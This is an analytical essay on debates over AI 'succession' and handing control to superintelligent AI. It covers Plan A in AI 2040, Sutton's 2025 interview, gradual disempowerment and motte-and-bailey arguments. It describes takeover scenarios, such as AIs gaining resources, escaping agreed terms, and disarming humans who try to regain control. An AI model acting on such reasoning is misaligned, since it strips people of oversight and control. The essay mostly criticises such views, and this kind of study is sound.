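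Scott Alexander has described several versions of handover. Teslo thinks Alexander favours one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that it has the aims they intended), and then prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Nearly all the difficulty is in checking that the AI is aligned. The handover may give people a better world than they could have designed, but if they are wrong about the AI's aims, they will have given up the means of correcting the mistake.

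In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. The estimate is one observer's impression, not a survey result, but it concerns people who work on preventing AI disasters. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

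### Why people who fear extinction would hand over power

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from people who think superintelligence could easily kill everyone. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out what its six authors call Plan A. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the countries deter cheating by being able to destroy each other's computing facilities. These steps delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

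The authors describe the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, though they do try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. They don't expect humans to keep effective control without something like it. They also fear that if a company managed to align its AIs, a tiny group of people, or perhaps one person, would command "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months and could take over the world.

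Under this plan, people slow down before handing over control. Teslo regards it as the most concrete account of handover, and its supplement on alignment includes a "handoff" phase. One author, replying to a reader, wrote that by the end AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that people should then mostly hand off to them, but conceded that making AIs that good might be very difficult. In the epilogue, people receive claims to shares of space, and the rules forbid slavery and torture.

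Humans in this future would therefore own a great deal while AIs made most of the difficult decisions. If the AIs respected the owners' wishes, the owners would still have control in the sense of setting goals and achieving them. They would be like someone who owns a building and pays a manager to run it, except that a building's owner can usually understand the accounts and sack the manager.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, has stressed reversibility. According to the summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the pause could continue if researchers had not solved alignment. Plan A is therefore very different from a promise to obey whatever AI comes first. The decision to end the pause is also especially important, because a full handover would be much harder to reverse than a delay.

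The argument became public in November 2026, when Mills reported that rival executives were pushing back against the view, which they attributed to people at Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

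Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, and argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent. The nearest exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. Williams and Mowshowitz can both be partly right, since Amodei's colleagues can disagree with him, but a slide and other people's remarks are weak grounds for dismissing what Amodei has repeatedly said about his own view.

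The dispute is partly about what counts as giving up control. Mowshowitz points out that people already leave some decisions to AIs whenever they let one write code. Castro distinguishes letting machines govern people from letting them do more of the work. People have delegated a decision, rather than given up control of it, if they can take it back. A hospital that uses an AI to schedule operations has delegated a task if its staff can overrule the schedule and could run the hospital without the AI. If nobody remembers how to do that, the hospital has given up some control, even if its written policy keeps staff in charge.

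Mowshowitz challenges the people who oppose handover. He thinks the alternatives he has heard either involve something worse or would soon fail, and the only plan he considers no more doomed than handover is not to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor and control other AIs, so that trustworthy systems stay ahead of dangerous ones and humans stay in charge of both. Mowshowitz reads this as a hope for steady improvement, which would need a limit on the speed of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. If Mowshowitz is right, anyone who wants superintelligence soon has to accept a large risk of ceding control, even if they wouldn't recommend ceding it.

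### AIs as fellow citizens

Sutton wants AIs to be neither guardians nor servants. At the Toronto conference in 2023, he suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. He excluded self-driving cars, for example, Rifat reports, but thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

He also warned that if humans try to hold AIs in an inferior position, the AIs might eventually assert their place as our "successors". This could be a prudent reason to treat them well. But he is also admitting that they could take that place without our permission, which makes the relationship less equal than the word "citizens" suggests.

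By 2025 Sutton had a political slogan for the idea, "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He recommended it at a conference in Edmonton, reported in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He contrasted it with centralised control, which for people includes tariffs, sanctions and restrictions on speech, and for AI includes calls for a pause, limits on computing power and alignment with people's goals. He said the arguments for controlling AIs and for controlling people were "eerily similar" and driven by fear. *The future of AI*, his abstract for a talk, draws the same parallel between the politics of AI and of people.

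This argument has some merit, since many rulers have justified censorship by pointing to a danger, and a dictator would want to seize an agency that controlled all AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also mentions Nyholm's point that control over oneself is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. Vacek answers that we should still want limited but considerable control over AIs. Which of them is right about a given AI depends partly on whether it has interests that control could harm. Sutton assumes that powerful AIs are enough like people for his analogy to hold.

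Cooperation among people also depends on conditions that AIs might remove. Most of us are roughly equal in strength, and where we aren't, police and courts restrain the strong. Sutton himself said that humans often "suck" at cooperation. Superintelligent AIs might be much better at it, but they could cooperate with each other and leave us out.

A party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in whatever it is least bad at, but the gain may not cover its cost of living. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor and the lorry arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because their work was no longer worth the price of their feed. Humans have one great advantage over horses because we own property and vote, but an AI could become a citizen with the same rights.

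If a million AIs could vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber humans within fourteen years. Countries could give all copies of a system a single vote, or reserve some decisions for humans. Either rule would restrain AIs to protect people, and Sutton would have to decide whether it was sensible constitutional law or centralised control based on fear.

Sutton has another reason for being relaxed about ceding control. His episode of Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory* is titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Other writers have also argued that we can't lose what we never had. But control comes in degrees, and humanity has had some. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, and governments stumble into wars they didn't want, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering.

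The argument also leaves out that a world nobody controls can still suit humans fairly well if humans do all the work in it. No single person or group controls markets, wars or fashions, but until now they have all depended on decisions by people, who need food and breathable air and mostly want their children to live.

### Does coexistence collapse into replacement?

Torres doubts that any of the three versions would last. Torres describes Silicon Valley's programme as two steps: create or become a new posthuman species, and then replace humanity with it. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view", and people who accept both hold the "replacement view". Torres thinks this difference, though large in theory, would vanish in practice for the reason already given against extinction neutralism, which is that posthumans would have no use for us and could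 use our resources for other things.

Torres places nearly all of Silicon Valley's futurists somewhere between indifference to our species' survival (neutralism) and actively wanting our extinction. Torres includes the philosopher Toby Ord among them. Ord writes that fulfilling our potential would probably transform us into something beyond today's humanity, but he never says that our species should then die out. Torres thinks our survival would matter as little to posthumans as the white rhino's survival matters to our economy.

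The rhino is a better test than Torres may have intended. There were fewer than a hundred southern white rhinos around 1900, and there are now about 16,000, because committed people who had no economic need for them protected them in time. Only two northern white rhinos are left, both female, because poachers and wars reached them first. Uselessness didn't decide the outcome in either case.

So the argument needs a further premise, that posthumans wouldn't care about humans for our own sake. Once AIs have spread through the solar system, they would have to care almost nothing for us, because the sunlight calculation shows that even very slight concern would be reason enough to leave us our daylight. While they still live on Earth and want our land and electricity, the argument could still work if they cared somewhat more.

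How well the premise holds also depends on who shapes the AIs' goals. It is most plausible for Schmidhuber's future, in which AIs set their own goals and compete for resources, and it is also strong against Sutton, who doesn't want us to impose our goals on them. It is weaker against supporters of handover, who would give power only to an AI they had good reason to believe cared about people. Such an AI might keep people even if they weren't useful, as parents keep their children. Torres could fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to build such an AI or ensure that its successors care too, but then coexistence fails because of a technical problem that someone might solve.

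Neutralism also fits fewer of these views than Torres suggests. Schmidhuber's "that's OK" refers to humans playing no significant role in space, and someone can accept that and still object strongly to our dying out. *AI 2040* isn't neutral about extinction, since it is a plan to prevent it. A neutralist would see no loss if the legacy humans disappeared, and so would have little reason to spend anything on protecting them.

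### Losing control without a fight

There may never be a moment when AIs take power or people hand it to them, although most of the discussion so far has imagined one. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could become unable "to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*) without any AI attacking anyone. It looks at the economy, the state and culture, which serve human preferences partly because they have always needed people to make them work.

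Companies pay wages and make things that people want because they need workers and customers. If AIs do the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't. If the whole economy grew by 30 per cent a year and people's income by 5 per cent, after twenty years people would be about 2.7 times as rich, but their share of all income would have fallen from 100 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and these people would at first suffer only the relative kind. The absolute kind would start when AI-run businesses, by then doing nearly all the buying, outbid them for land and electricity.

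Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some influence even between elections. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police would need its citizens much less. In some countries that live on oil, citizens already get generous benefits but have very little say in government. Culture could also drift if AIs wrote most of the news, songs and stories and provided much of people's company. AIs might then teach people what to want, even if people still voted and shopped freely.

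In the past, one of these systems could correct another. Voters could regulate companies, and a popular movement could bring down a government. If all three drifted at once, companies could fund politics that protected them. Nobody would need to intend this, since each business that automated and each ministry that cut its staff would have had good reasons.

People could prevent this if they noticed they were losing influence and acted while their votes still counted. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose include measuring how much influence humans have, increasing it, and limiting the influence of AIs. Owning shares in AI companies would help too, as long as courts enforced the owners' rights. But each step towards disempowerment would make people richer or save them trouble, so they would have the least reason to object while objecting could still work.

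A deliberate handover could start from a much better position, with the terms written down. But people who have given up power can't enforce the terms. In 1911 Britain's House of Lords, under heavy pressure, gave up its power to block taxes. Nobody harmed the lords, and they kept their titles and land. By 1919 the tax on the largest inheritances had reached 40 per cent, and over the following decades many families sold their estates or pulled down their houses. The people who outvoted the lords shared a country and a legal system with them, and didn't want them to starve. Humans might have less in common with whoever governed after a handover to AIs.

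The AIs might also change. The system that accepted the original terms could redesign itself or lose ground to rivals that had never accepted them, as would happen among the competing AIs Schmidhuber describes. Humans might change their minds too. People born after the handover would never have agreed to the terms, and some would probably want control back. An AI that foresaw this and believed it governed better than they would might disarm them long before they tried to regain control.

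## Richard Sutton's 2025 interview, passage by passage

The last twelve minutes of Sutton's September 2025 interview with Patel contain several examples of *slippage*, which means changing framings mid-conversation without saying so. Most of the interview is about whether large language models can become truly intelligent, which Sutton doubts because they learn from human text and not from their own experience. When Patel brings up succession, Sutton talks about merger, power and offspring, and compares humans to the Neanderthals, who died out.

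The slippage may be unintentional. People often drift when they talk without notes, and Sutton volunteers several points that someone trying to mislead an audience would leave out.

### "Digital intelligence or augmented humans"

Sutton begins by calling succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable. Succession to augmented humans would be a form of merger, while succession to digital intelligence could mean either replacement or ceded control, so the phrase covers three of the four framings. Rifat reports that in 2023 Sutton already thought people would inevitably augment their capabilities.

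But he mentions augmented humans only once more, when he sums up his argument for inevitability. Everything he says later about design, pride and offspring is about AIs. A listener who was reassured because the opening seemed to leave room for people could easily miss this omission. Sutton repeated the argument in Beijing in June 2026, in a debate with the anthropologist Xiang Biao. In Dai Jingjing's edited Chinese transcript (2026), his conclusion mentions only AI.

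Merger also looks less reassuring in light of something Sutton said a few minutes earlier. He and Patel were discussing AIs that send out copies of themselves to learn and then absorb what the copies bring back. Sutton warned that the new information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way". The same could happen to a person whose implant delivered an AI's conclusions straight to the brain. The AI would then control someone who still looked like an augmented human.

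### The four-part argument

Sutton gives four premises for thinking succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

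Patel agrees with all four, so neither man tests them.

Sutton uses the lack of consensus to explain why nobody will stop the process. There is plainly no consensus today, but countries can disagree about how to run the world and still agree to forbid one thing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Mowshowitz similarly rejects the assumption that humans will never be able to coordinate. Xiang told Sutton in Beijing that he didn't expect AI to replace humans, because social tensions would become politically unacceptable first and governments would have to intervene. He also thought the danger of conflict between the great powers might force them to step back, and compared this to nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

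Sutton's best defence is that he predicts succession only "eventually". In the Beijing version of the argument, he says that the discovery may come quickly or slowly, but that somebody will make it somewhere. A ban would therefore have to work everywhere and forever, which would be hard for any treaty to achieve. It would be especially hard to enforce if Sutton succeeded in his current project, an AI that runs on about 20 watts, because inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city but not a machine that uses as much as a light bulb. Still, a ban that held for a century would make an enormous difference to everyone now alive, even if succession came in the end.

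Sutton has not always been so certain that researchers will succeed. In slides from about a decade earlier, he asks whether AI will "eventually, inevitably happen" and answers "Very probably, say 90%". One way it could fail to happen was if we destroyed ourselves first. He gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Jin Yezi's *When Will the "Era of Experience" Have Its ChatGPT Moment?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he gave a 10 per cent chance that people would understand intelligence deeply by 2030, and again 50 per cent by 2040. He has therefore become less confident about the near future, even though AI has advanced enormously.

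Ninety per cent is high, but a chain of likely steps is less likely than any one of them. If each of the four premises had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. To make the conclusion 90 per cent likely, each premise would have to be about 97 per cent likely. These numbers only illustrate the point, since the premises aren't independent and Sutton would probably rate some of them higher. The argument could also survive if one premise were false. Engineers might build a superintelligence without understanding how intelligence works, just as people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

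### What follows if the most intelligent gain power?

Sutton's argument depends most on the premise about resources and power, because without it we could have superintelligent machines and still control them. The obvious evidence for the premise is that humans dominate other animals. It fits relations among humans less well, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. Sutton could reply that the differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between us and a superintelligence.

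An AI might also gain resources for somebody else. A fund manager, for example, can control billions that belong to pensioners but has to hand the money over when they ask for it. Sutton's conclusion that humans will lose control follows only if the AIs keep what they gain, or at least decide how to use it. He expects this because he thinks people won't be able to keep superintelligent AIs as servants, though he doesn't give this reason in the interview. The slides warn that "super-intelligent slaves" would become "super-intelligent adversaries".

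Even if we grant the premise, it supports only ceded control, because it is about who will have power and not how they will use it. Britain overtook the Netherlands as the leading trading power in the eighteenth century, and the Dutch remained rich. The British also took control of Tasmania, where violence and disease killed almost all the Aboriginal people within about forty years. Someone who knew only that power was about to shift could not have predicted which outcome would follow.

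Sutton acknowledges that the premise doesn't show that the result would be good, either. He tells Patel that succession could have "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes", and that he is trying to be realistic and ask how we should feel about it. Mowshowitz, who is not a successionist, credits him with repeatedly saying that we should steer towards good futures and choose them carefully.

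This is more careful than what Sutton says elsewhere. Three months earlier, according to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good", which rules out bad outcomes. His abstract for a talk in February 2026 calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and concludes that we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability can't justify all of these attitudes. Old age is inevitable for anyone who lives long enough, and it makes sense to face it with courage, but its inevitability is no reason to be proud of it.

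### From replicators to designers

Sutton offers two reasons to think positively about succession. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. This is a good reason to be glad of the discovery, but it doesn't tell us what people or machines would do with it. In his old slides, Sutton groups AI with another great discovery, the splitting of the atom, which he notes led to "both atomic power and atomic bombs".

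For the second reason, he asks us to "step aside from being a human" and take the point of view of the universe. He says the universe has had four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing anything about intelligence. A designed thing begins as an idea in somebody's mind, so its makers can understand it and can improve it much faster. AI is a special case because it can design things itself, including other AIs.

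Sutton doesn't make clear what happens to humans. He says that future AIs may not replicate at all, and that "everything will be done by design and construction rather than by replication". If "everything" includes making new people, nobody will have babies and humans will die out, but if it covers only making AIs, humans can go on having children alongside them. The slides contained the milder claim that designed things would be "most prominent" in the new age, which would allow replicators to continue existing. The remark about "everything" is the closest the interview comes to replacement, but Sutton doesn't commit himself to it.

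He also says that designed intelligence is "intelligence that we do understand how it works", which is hard to reconcile with his own method of building it. The slides recommend "meta-design", in which engineers design only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. Engineers who work this way may know exactly how a system learns but have little idea what it has learned.

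Xiang made a different objection to the distinction. He argued that large language models are products of the age of replication, since they depend on the vast amount of standardised text that industrial societies and their bureaucracies have produced. Nobody could have built one in a society without writing. Sutton can accept this, because he thinks language models are a dead end. The objection would be a bigger problem for him if they turned out to be the route to superintelligence.

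Sutton concludes that "we should be proud" of bringing about the transition. But a transition isn't good just because it is big and new. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs also began a new stage in the history of life, which worked out well for mammals, but dinosaurs who foresaw it would have had every reason to want to prevent it.

### Calling AIs our offspring is a choice

Sutton then asks whether we should consider AIs part of humanity. "It's our choice," he tells Patel. He says we could call them our offspring, be proud of them and celebrate their achievements, or we could say they aren't us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice, and says he likes such contradictions.

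This is the descendant framing. Like Moravec, Sutton openly presents kinship with AIs as a decision. But the decision can only change how we feel about AIs and perhaps how we treat them. Calling an AI our child wouldn't stop it from taking our farmland.

Sutton also ties each label to a feeling, pride for offspring and horror for strangers, but the labels and feelings don't always match. Many people love whales without considering them family, and some parents are horrified by what their children have done. Patel's first objection relies on the possibility that our offspring can horrify us. He asks us to set AI aside and consider future generations of humans, who will be more numerous, more capable and perhaps more intelligent than we are.

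Sutton suggests that we may be like the Neanderthals "that give rise to Homo sapiens", and may give rise to a new group of people in turn. The biology is wrong, since the Neanderthals were mostly our cousins and only in small part our ancestors. They also vanished within several thousand years of our ancestors' spread across Europe, which makes them a poor example for encouraging people to think positively.

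Patel then argues that counting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't remove the concern about beings we don't fully understand gaining so much power so fast. The Nazis were humans, he says, and we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we thought they would be Nazis.

Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over what happens. They don't decide who controls the atom bombs, and even citizens hardly control their own states. That may be true, but Patel asked whether kinship makes a successor safe. Sutton has moved from the descendant framing to ceded control without saying so, and he doesn't answer Patel's point about the Nazis.

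The reply wouldn't remove Patel's worry even if everyone were as powerless as Sutton suggests. A Jewish shopkeeper in Berlin in 1932 had almost no influence over who would govern Germany, but their life depended on it. People with little power have more reason than anyone to care who has it, because they can't protect themselves if the wrong people get it.

### Humanity's poor record

Sutton then says that much depends on how we feel about change. People who think the present situation is good will be suspicious of change, but he thinks the situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He says humanity's record hasn't been very good, though it may be the best there has been.

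This passage fits several framings, because a poor record could be a reason to replace humans, improve them, put somebody else in charge or just govern better. It shows that improvement is possible, but not that AIs would bring it. To show that they would, Sutton would have to compare our record with what a successor would probably do, and we have no record of a superintelligence running anything. By his own account, humans may be the best the world has had so far, so anything new has a fairly high standard to meet.

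Patel's second objection is that the word "change" describes the Bolshevik Revolution as well as the Industrial Revolution. Someone in Russia in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was doing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed "before signing on the dotted line". Patel wants to understand the change AI will bring and, as far as possible, make it good for humans.

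Sutton mostly accepts this. "We should be concerned about our future," he says, and we should try to make it good. Critics who quote only his talk of inevitability might not expect him to commit to that much. He then qualifies this by warning against entitlement, the idea that because we were here first we should always do well. But Patel had asked to see the terms before agreeing to them, which a person can do without feeling entitled to anything. He had not asked for a guarantee that humans would always do well.

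### Advice to pursue local goals

Sutton next asks a moral question, how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future, and then a factual one, how much control we do have. He answers the factual question, saying that we have limited control over humanity's long-term future and much more over our own goals and families, and he recommends working towards these local goals. He calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, because other people want something else and the result will be conflict.

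This is often sensible advice for an individual. Most people can do more for their children than for the galaxy, and many people have done terrible things for the sake of a perfect future. But local goals depend on what happens elsewhere. A couple can plan carefully for retirement and lose everything in a war they could not influence. If AIs gain most of the world's resources, as Sutton predicts, whether a family can keep its home may depend on those AIs.

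The advice also affects people unequally. An engineer at a leading AI company can treat their work as a purely local goal and still help to change the whole world. If everybody else looks after their own affairs, the few who build superintelligence will shape the future with less opposition. And if it is aggressive to tell other people how the future should go, it seems aggressive too to build a superintelligence that all of them will have to live with.

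Patel offers a compromise that compares AIs to children. He says parents shouldn't plan for their son to be president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can teach both children good values in case they end up with power, and we could do the same for AIs. Sutton asks whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel doesn't think so, but points out that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without first settling what true morality is.

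Sutton answers only part of the objection. He says "That's all good" about teaching general principles to children, but he doesn't say whether engineers should teach them to AIs. He adds that children will always develop values that their parents and grandparents find strange. He had given a fuller answer in Singapore, where he said, according to NUS News, that we should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves. He wants a world where AIs find it natural to cooperate, because anyone who grows up where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate.

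That could work well while AIs need something from us. But Patel was asking about children who end up "in positions of power", where they could get what they wanted without anyone's cooperation. Their upbringing matters most then, because their surroundings no longer keep them honest.

### Can succession be both inevitable and voluntary?

Near the end, Sutton says he wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and calls this "a very important point". Ten minutes earlier he had called succession inevitable, and Patel doesn't ask how an inevitable succession could be voluntary.

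Both can be true of some events. Somebody in a large city will almost certainly get married next Saturday, yet every couple is free to call off the wedding. Sutton gave a similar answer in Beijing nine months later. In Dai's transcript, he says that nobody has to build AI, since people can become novelists or philosophers instead, but that many people's separate decisions add up to a trend that is almost impossible to stop. He concludes that we choose the direction of the universe only collectively, and that as individuals we have almost no choice about it but full choice about our own lives. He advises against trying to control the outcome or be a saviour, because he thinks it would probably backfire.

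Nobody could opt out of a world run by a superintelligence, however, whereas a wedding hardly affects people who don't attend. "Voluntary" therefore fits a researcher who joins an AI company, and perhaps someone who chooses an implant, but not the rest of the public or people born after the change.

The idea of a collective choice is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's first premise, because if humanity has no common point of view, it can't choose the way a person or a parliament does. Its "choice" is more like a traffic jam, which results from thousands of drivers' decisions although none of them wanted it. People can sometimes choose such outcomes together, but they usually need a common rule. In 2006 Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and residents, most of whom had opposed the charge beforehand, voted to keep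 it.

A binding rule about superintelligence would need some authority to enforce it, and Sutton distrusts such authorities. Gong Weiwei (2026) reports in *Turing Award Winner vs Anthropologist* that Sutton warned in Beijing of a few institutions using public fear to gain monopoly control of a technology. That danger is real, but succession is voluntary for the public as a whole only if the public can refuse it, and refusal has no effect unless someone can stop the people who would go ahead anyway. Sutton prefers decentralised cooperation, which offers no obvious way to stop them.

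Sutton could say that succession is inevitable and only its form is voluntary. A dying woman can't choose to live, but she can still make choices that matter greatly to her, such as where to spend her last months and who gets her house. People might likewise choose how fast succession comes, or what protection humans get. This is probably the fairest reading of the interview, since Sutton presents voluntary change as a goal and doesn't predict it. But it still requires a way to make the fastest builders wait for everyone else. If people found one, they could perhaps also use it to make those builders stop, and then succession would not be inevitable.

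### The five questions

Taken as a whole, the interview answers some of the five questions much better than others.

| | What Sutton says | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Do biological humans go on existing?** | Successors may include augmented humans | Whether anyone without augmentation survives |
| **Who holds power?** | The most intelligent beings, meaning AIs or augmented humans | Which of the two, and whether other humans keep any say |
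| **What ties the successor to us?** | We design it, and can choose to call it our offspring | Whether it must share any of our values |
| **Predicting, permitting or wishing?** | He predicts succession, encourages people to feel proud of it and says it could go badly | Which outcomes he would reject |
| **Must the people affected agree?** | Change should be voluntary | Who has to agree, to what, and what happens if they refuse |

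Sutton comes closest to addressing human survival in later remarks. China Daily reports that in July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that humans and AIs can coexist only if they respect each other. He also suggested that people might one day use digital means to rebuild their minds after death, much as an AI can restart when its power is restored. Coexistence implies that humans survive, but he made it conditional on mutual respect, and rebuilding a mind digitally would bring back the person but not as a biological human.

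Sutton could clear up much of this by describing one of the bad outcomes he mentions in the interview. If his example were a world of thriving AIs with no humans left, he would be rejecting replacement, but a world where humans permanently controlled AIs would suggest that he has very different hopes.

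## Why shifting between the claims makes them hard to criticise

Sutton moves through several framings in twelve minutes, and other speakers do it in a sentence or two. This makes their claims hard to criticise, because an objection usually applies to one claim, and a speaker who has switched to another can answer it correctly without defending the first. Critics also switch between the claims, usually towards the most alarming one.

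### How speakers and critics shift

The simplest way to shift is to join two outcomes with "or", as Sutton did when he predicted succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans". Someone who gives machines a 50 per cent chance of running the world, and augmented humans a 45 per cent chance, can reasonably be 95 per cent sure that one or the other will, while being unsure about each. But someone who welcomes rule by machines or augmented humans seems to welcome either outcome, just as a host who says you may have tea or coffee is offering you either. A speaker who forecasts the pair and then tells us to welcome it has therefore approved of rule by machines, perhaps without noticing.

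Critics use "or" in the same way. Landymore writes that some leaders of the AI industry are "pretty okay with" humanity being "subjugated, replaced, or wiped out". This is true of anyone who would accept even one of the three. In the headline, "okay with" becomes "secretly hoping", and the only outcome mentioned is being wiped out.

Words such as "we", "humanity" and "extinction" have both a narrow and a wide sense, which allows another kind of shift. Someone might argue that we must prevent human extinction, that digital minds could outlive the Sun, and that we should therefore build them. Most listeners agree with the first step because they imagine people like themselves dying out, but the conclusion follows only if digital minds count as human.

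Speakers can also move from predicting something to approving of it. Guillaume Verdon does this in his notes on the principles of effective accelerationism, which Jan Kulveit (2025) quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Verdon first claims that, because of physics, futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy are far more likely. He then makes speeding up this process a goal of the movement. But even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help, just as iron's tendency to rust is no reason to stop painting bridges.

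Some people distinguish predicting an outcome from approving of it. One AI builder, for example, told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he also said that "we cannot stop at this point", while helping to build the technology. A prediction about your own actions is partly a decision, and it may come true because you kept going.

Finally, a speaker can answer a challenge to a bold claim by defending a modest one. Suppose a speaker tells a conference that machines should inherit the Earth, and a woman in the audience asks whether her children would have to make room for them. The speaker replies that she surely doesn't expect people to stay exactly as they are for a million years. The speaker has avoided her question by defending a claim that she and almost everyone else accept. Even Sigal Samuel, who wants to defeat the successionists, accepts in Vox that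 humans won't look the same in a thousand or a million years.

Several of these shifts can happen in one short conversation. Over drinks after Faggella's New York symposium, Samuel met a biologist who was excited about merging humans with AI. He wanted AI to work out how best to do it, and then wanted people to "take it off the leash" and let it control its own evolution and, through that, ours. By then he had moved from merger to ceded control. He added that only a select group of people would make it through the transformation, which left most people out of the future he was describing.

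### When is it a motte-and-bailey?

In a *motte-and-bailey* argument, someone argues for a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of argument in a 2005 paper criticising postmodernist writers. The name comes from some medieval castles, which had a tower on a steep mound, called the motte, above an enclosed yard, called the bailey. People preferred to live and work in the bailey, but it was hard to defend, so they retreated to the motte when attackers came and went back down when the attackers left.

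Kulveit thinks successionists often shift between a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable. The bold claim is that the forms we are likely to get, if we do nothing to prevent them, would be good. The modest claim gives very little support to the bold one, because some forms of succession could be desirable even if the likely ones are not.

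It is easy to accuse people of shifting between claims, because almost everyone holds some bold views and some modest ones. The accusation is fair only if the speaker's conclusion needs the bolder claim. Suppose someone says that a good successor is possible and concludes that philosophers should study what would make it good. The modest claim is enough to support that conclusion, so defending only that claim doesn't weaken their argument. But if they conclude that governments should let AI companies build whatever they like, they need the bolder claim that what the companies are likely to build would be good.

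It is hard to tell whether Faggella shifts between claims. Kulveit quotes him saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth, and at the symposium he mocked the idea of tying our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes". The words "forever" and "eternally" make these claims much more modest than they sound. Someone could agree with both and still want humans to run the world for another hundred thousand years. If Faggella only wants people to think about what should eventually follow us, he isn't using a motte-and-bailey. But if he wants them to hand over power this century, he also has to show that waiting would be worse.

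Sutton's 2023 advice not to resist succession also depends on a bold claim, that either the succession we are likely to get would be good or resisting it would be useless or harmful. In the 2025 interview he accepted that succession could turn out badly, which gives people a reason to resist at least the bad kinds. He may have changed his mind between the two remarks, however. That would be a motte-and-bailey only if he later returned to the old advice as if nobody had questioned it.

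A retreat from the bold claim to the modest one also requires the same person to make both. Some of Samuel's companions in New York were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going, and others wanted descendants who would move beyond humanity. If one of them makes the bold claim and another makes the modest one, neither has retreated. Critics can still find this frustrating, because whoever answers them can honestly say that they don't believe the bold claim.

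### Objections and the claims they miss

Most of the common objections to succession are good objections to one framing and irrelevant to another.

| Objection | What it applies to | What it misses | How a speaker can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"People would be killed"** | Violent replacement | Voluntary merger | "Nobody has to die, because we will merge with the machines." |
| **"It would no longer be me"** | Merger, especially uploading | Coexistence, in which people stay as they are | "You don't have to change. You can live alongside the AIs." |
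| **"We would have no say"** | Ceded control | Merger, if enhanced people stay in charge | "The AIs will be part of us, so we will be the ones deciding." |
| **"They are not our kin"** | The descendant framing | Any argument that doesn't depend on kinship | "Kinship doesn't matter. Their lives would be happier than ours." |

A speaker could make all four claims in one conversation. When someone worries about killing, the speaker says humans will merge with AIs. When someone else doesn't want to become a machine, the speaker says people can live quietly beside the AIs. When a third person asks who would be in charge, the speaker goes back to merger. Each answer avoids the objection just raised, but neither future meets all three, because people would have to merge with the AIs to have a say, and merging would leave them not quite themselves.

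For each objection, there may be a future that avoids it, but concluding that one future avoids them all is a familiar logical mistake. To answer the critics, the speaker has to describe a single future and defend it against all the objections.

The speaker might be able to do this by describing a future in which some people merge, others stay as they are, and a constitution protects both. But then the speaker has to explain how the constitution would keep the unmerged people safe from neighbours thousands of times more capable, and can't answer by changing the subject to merger.

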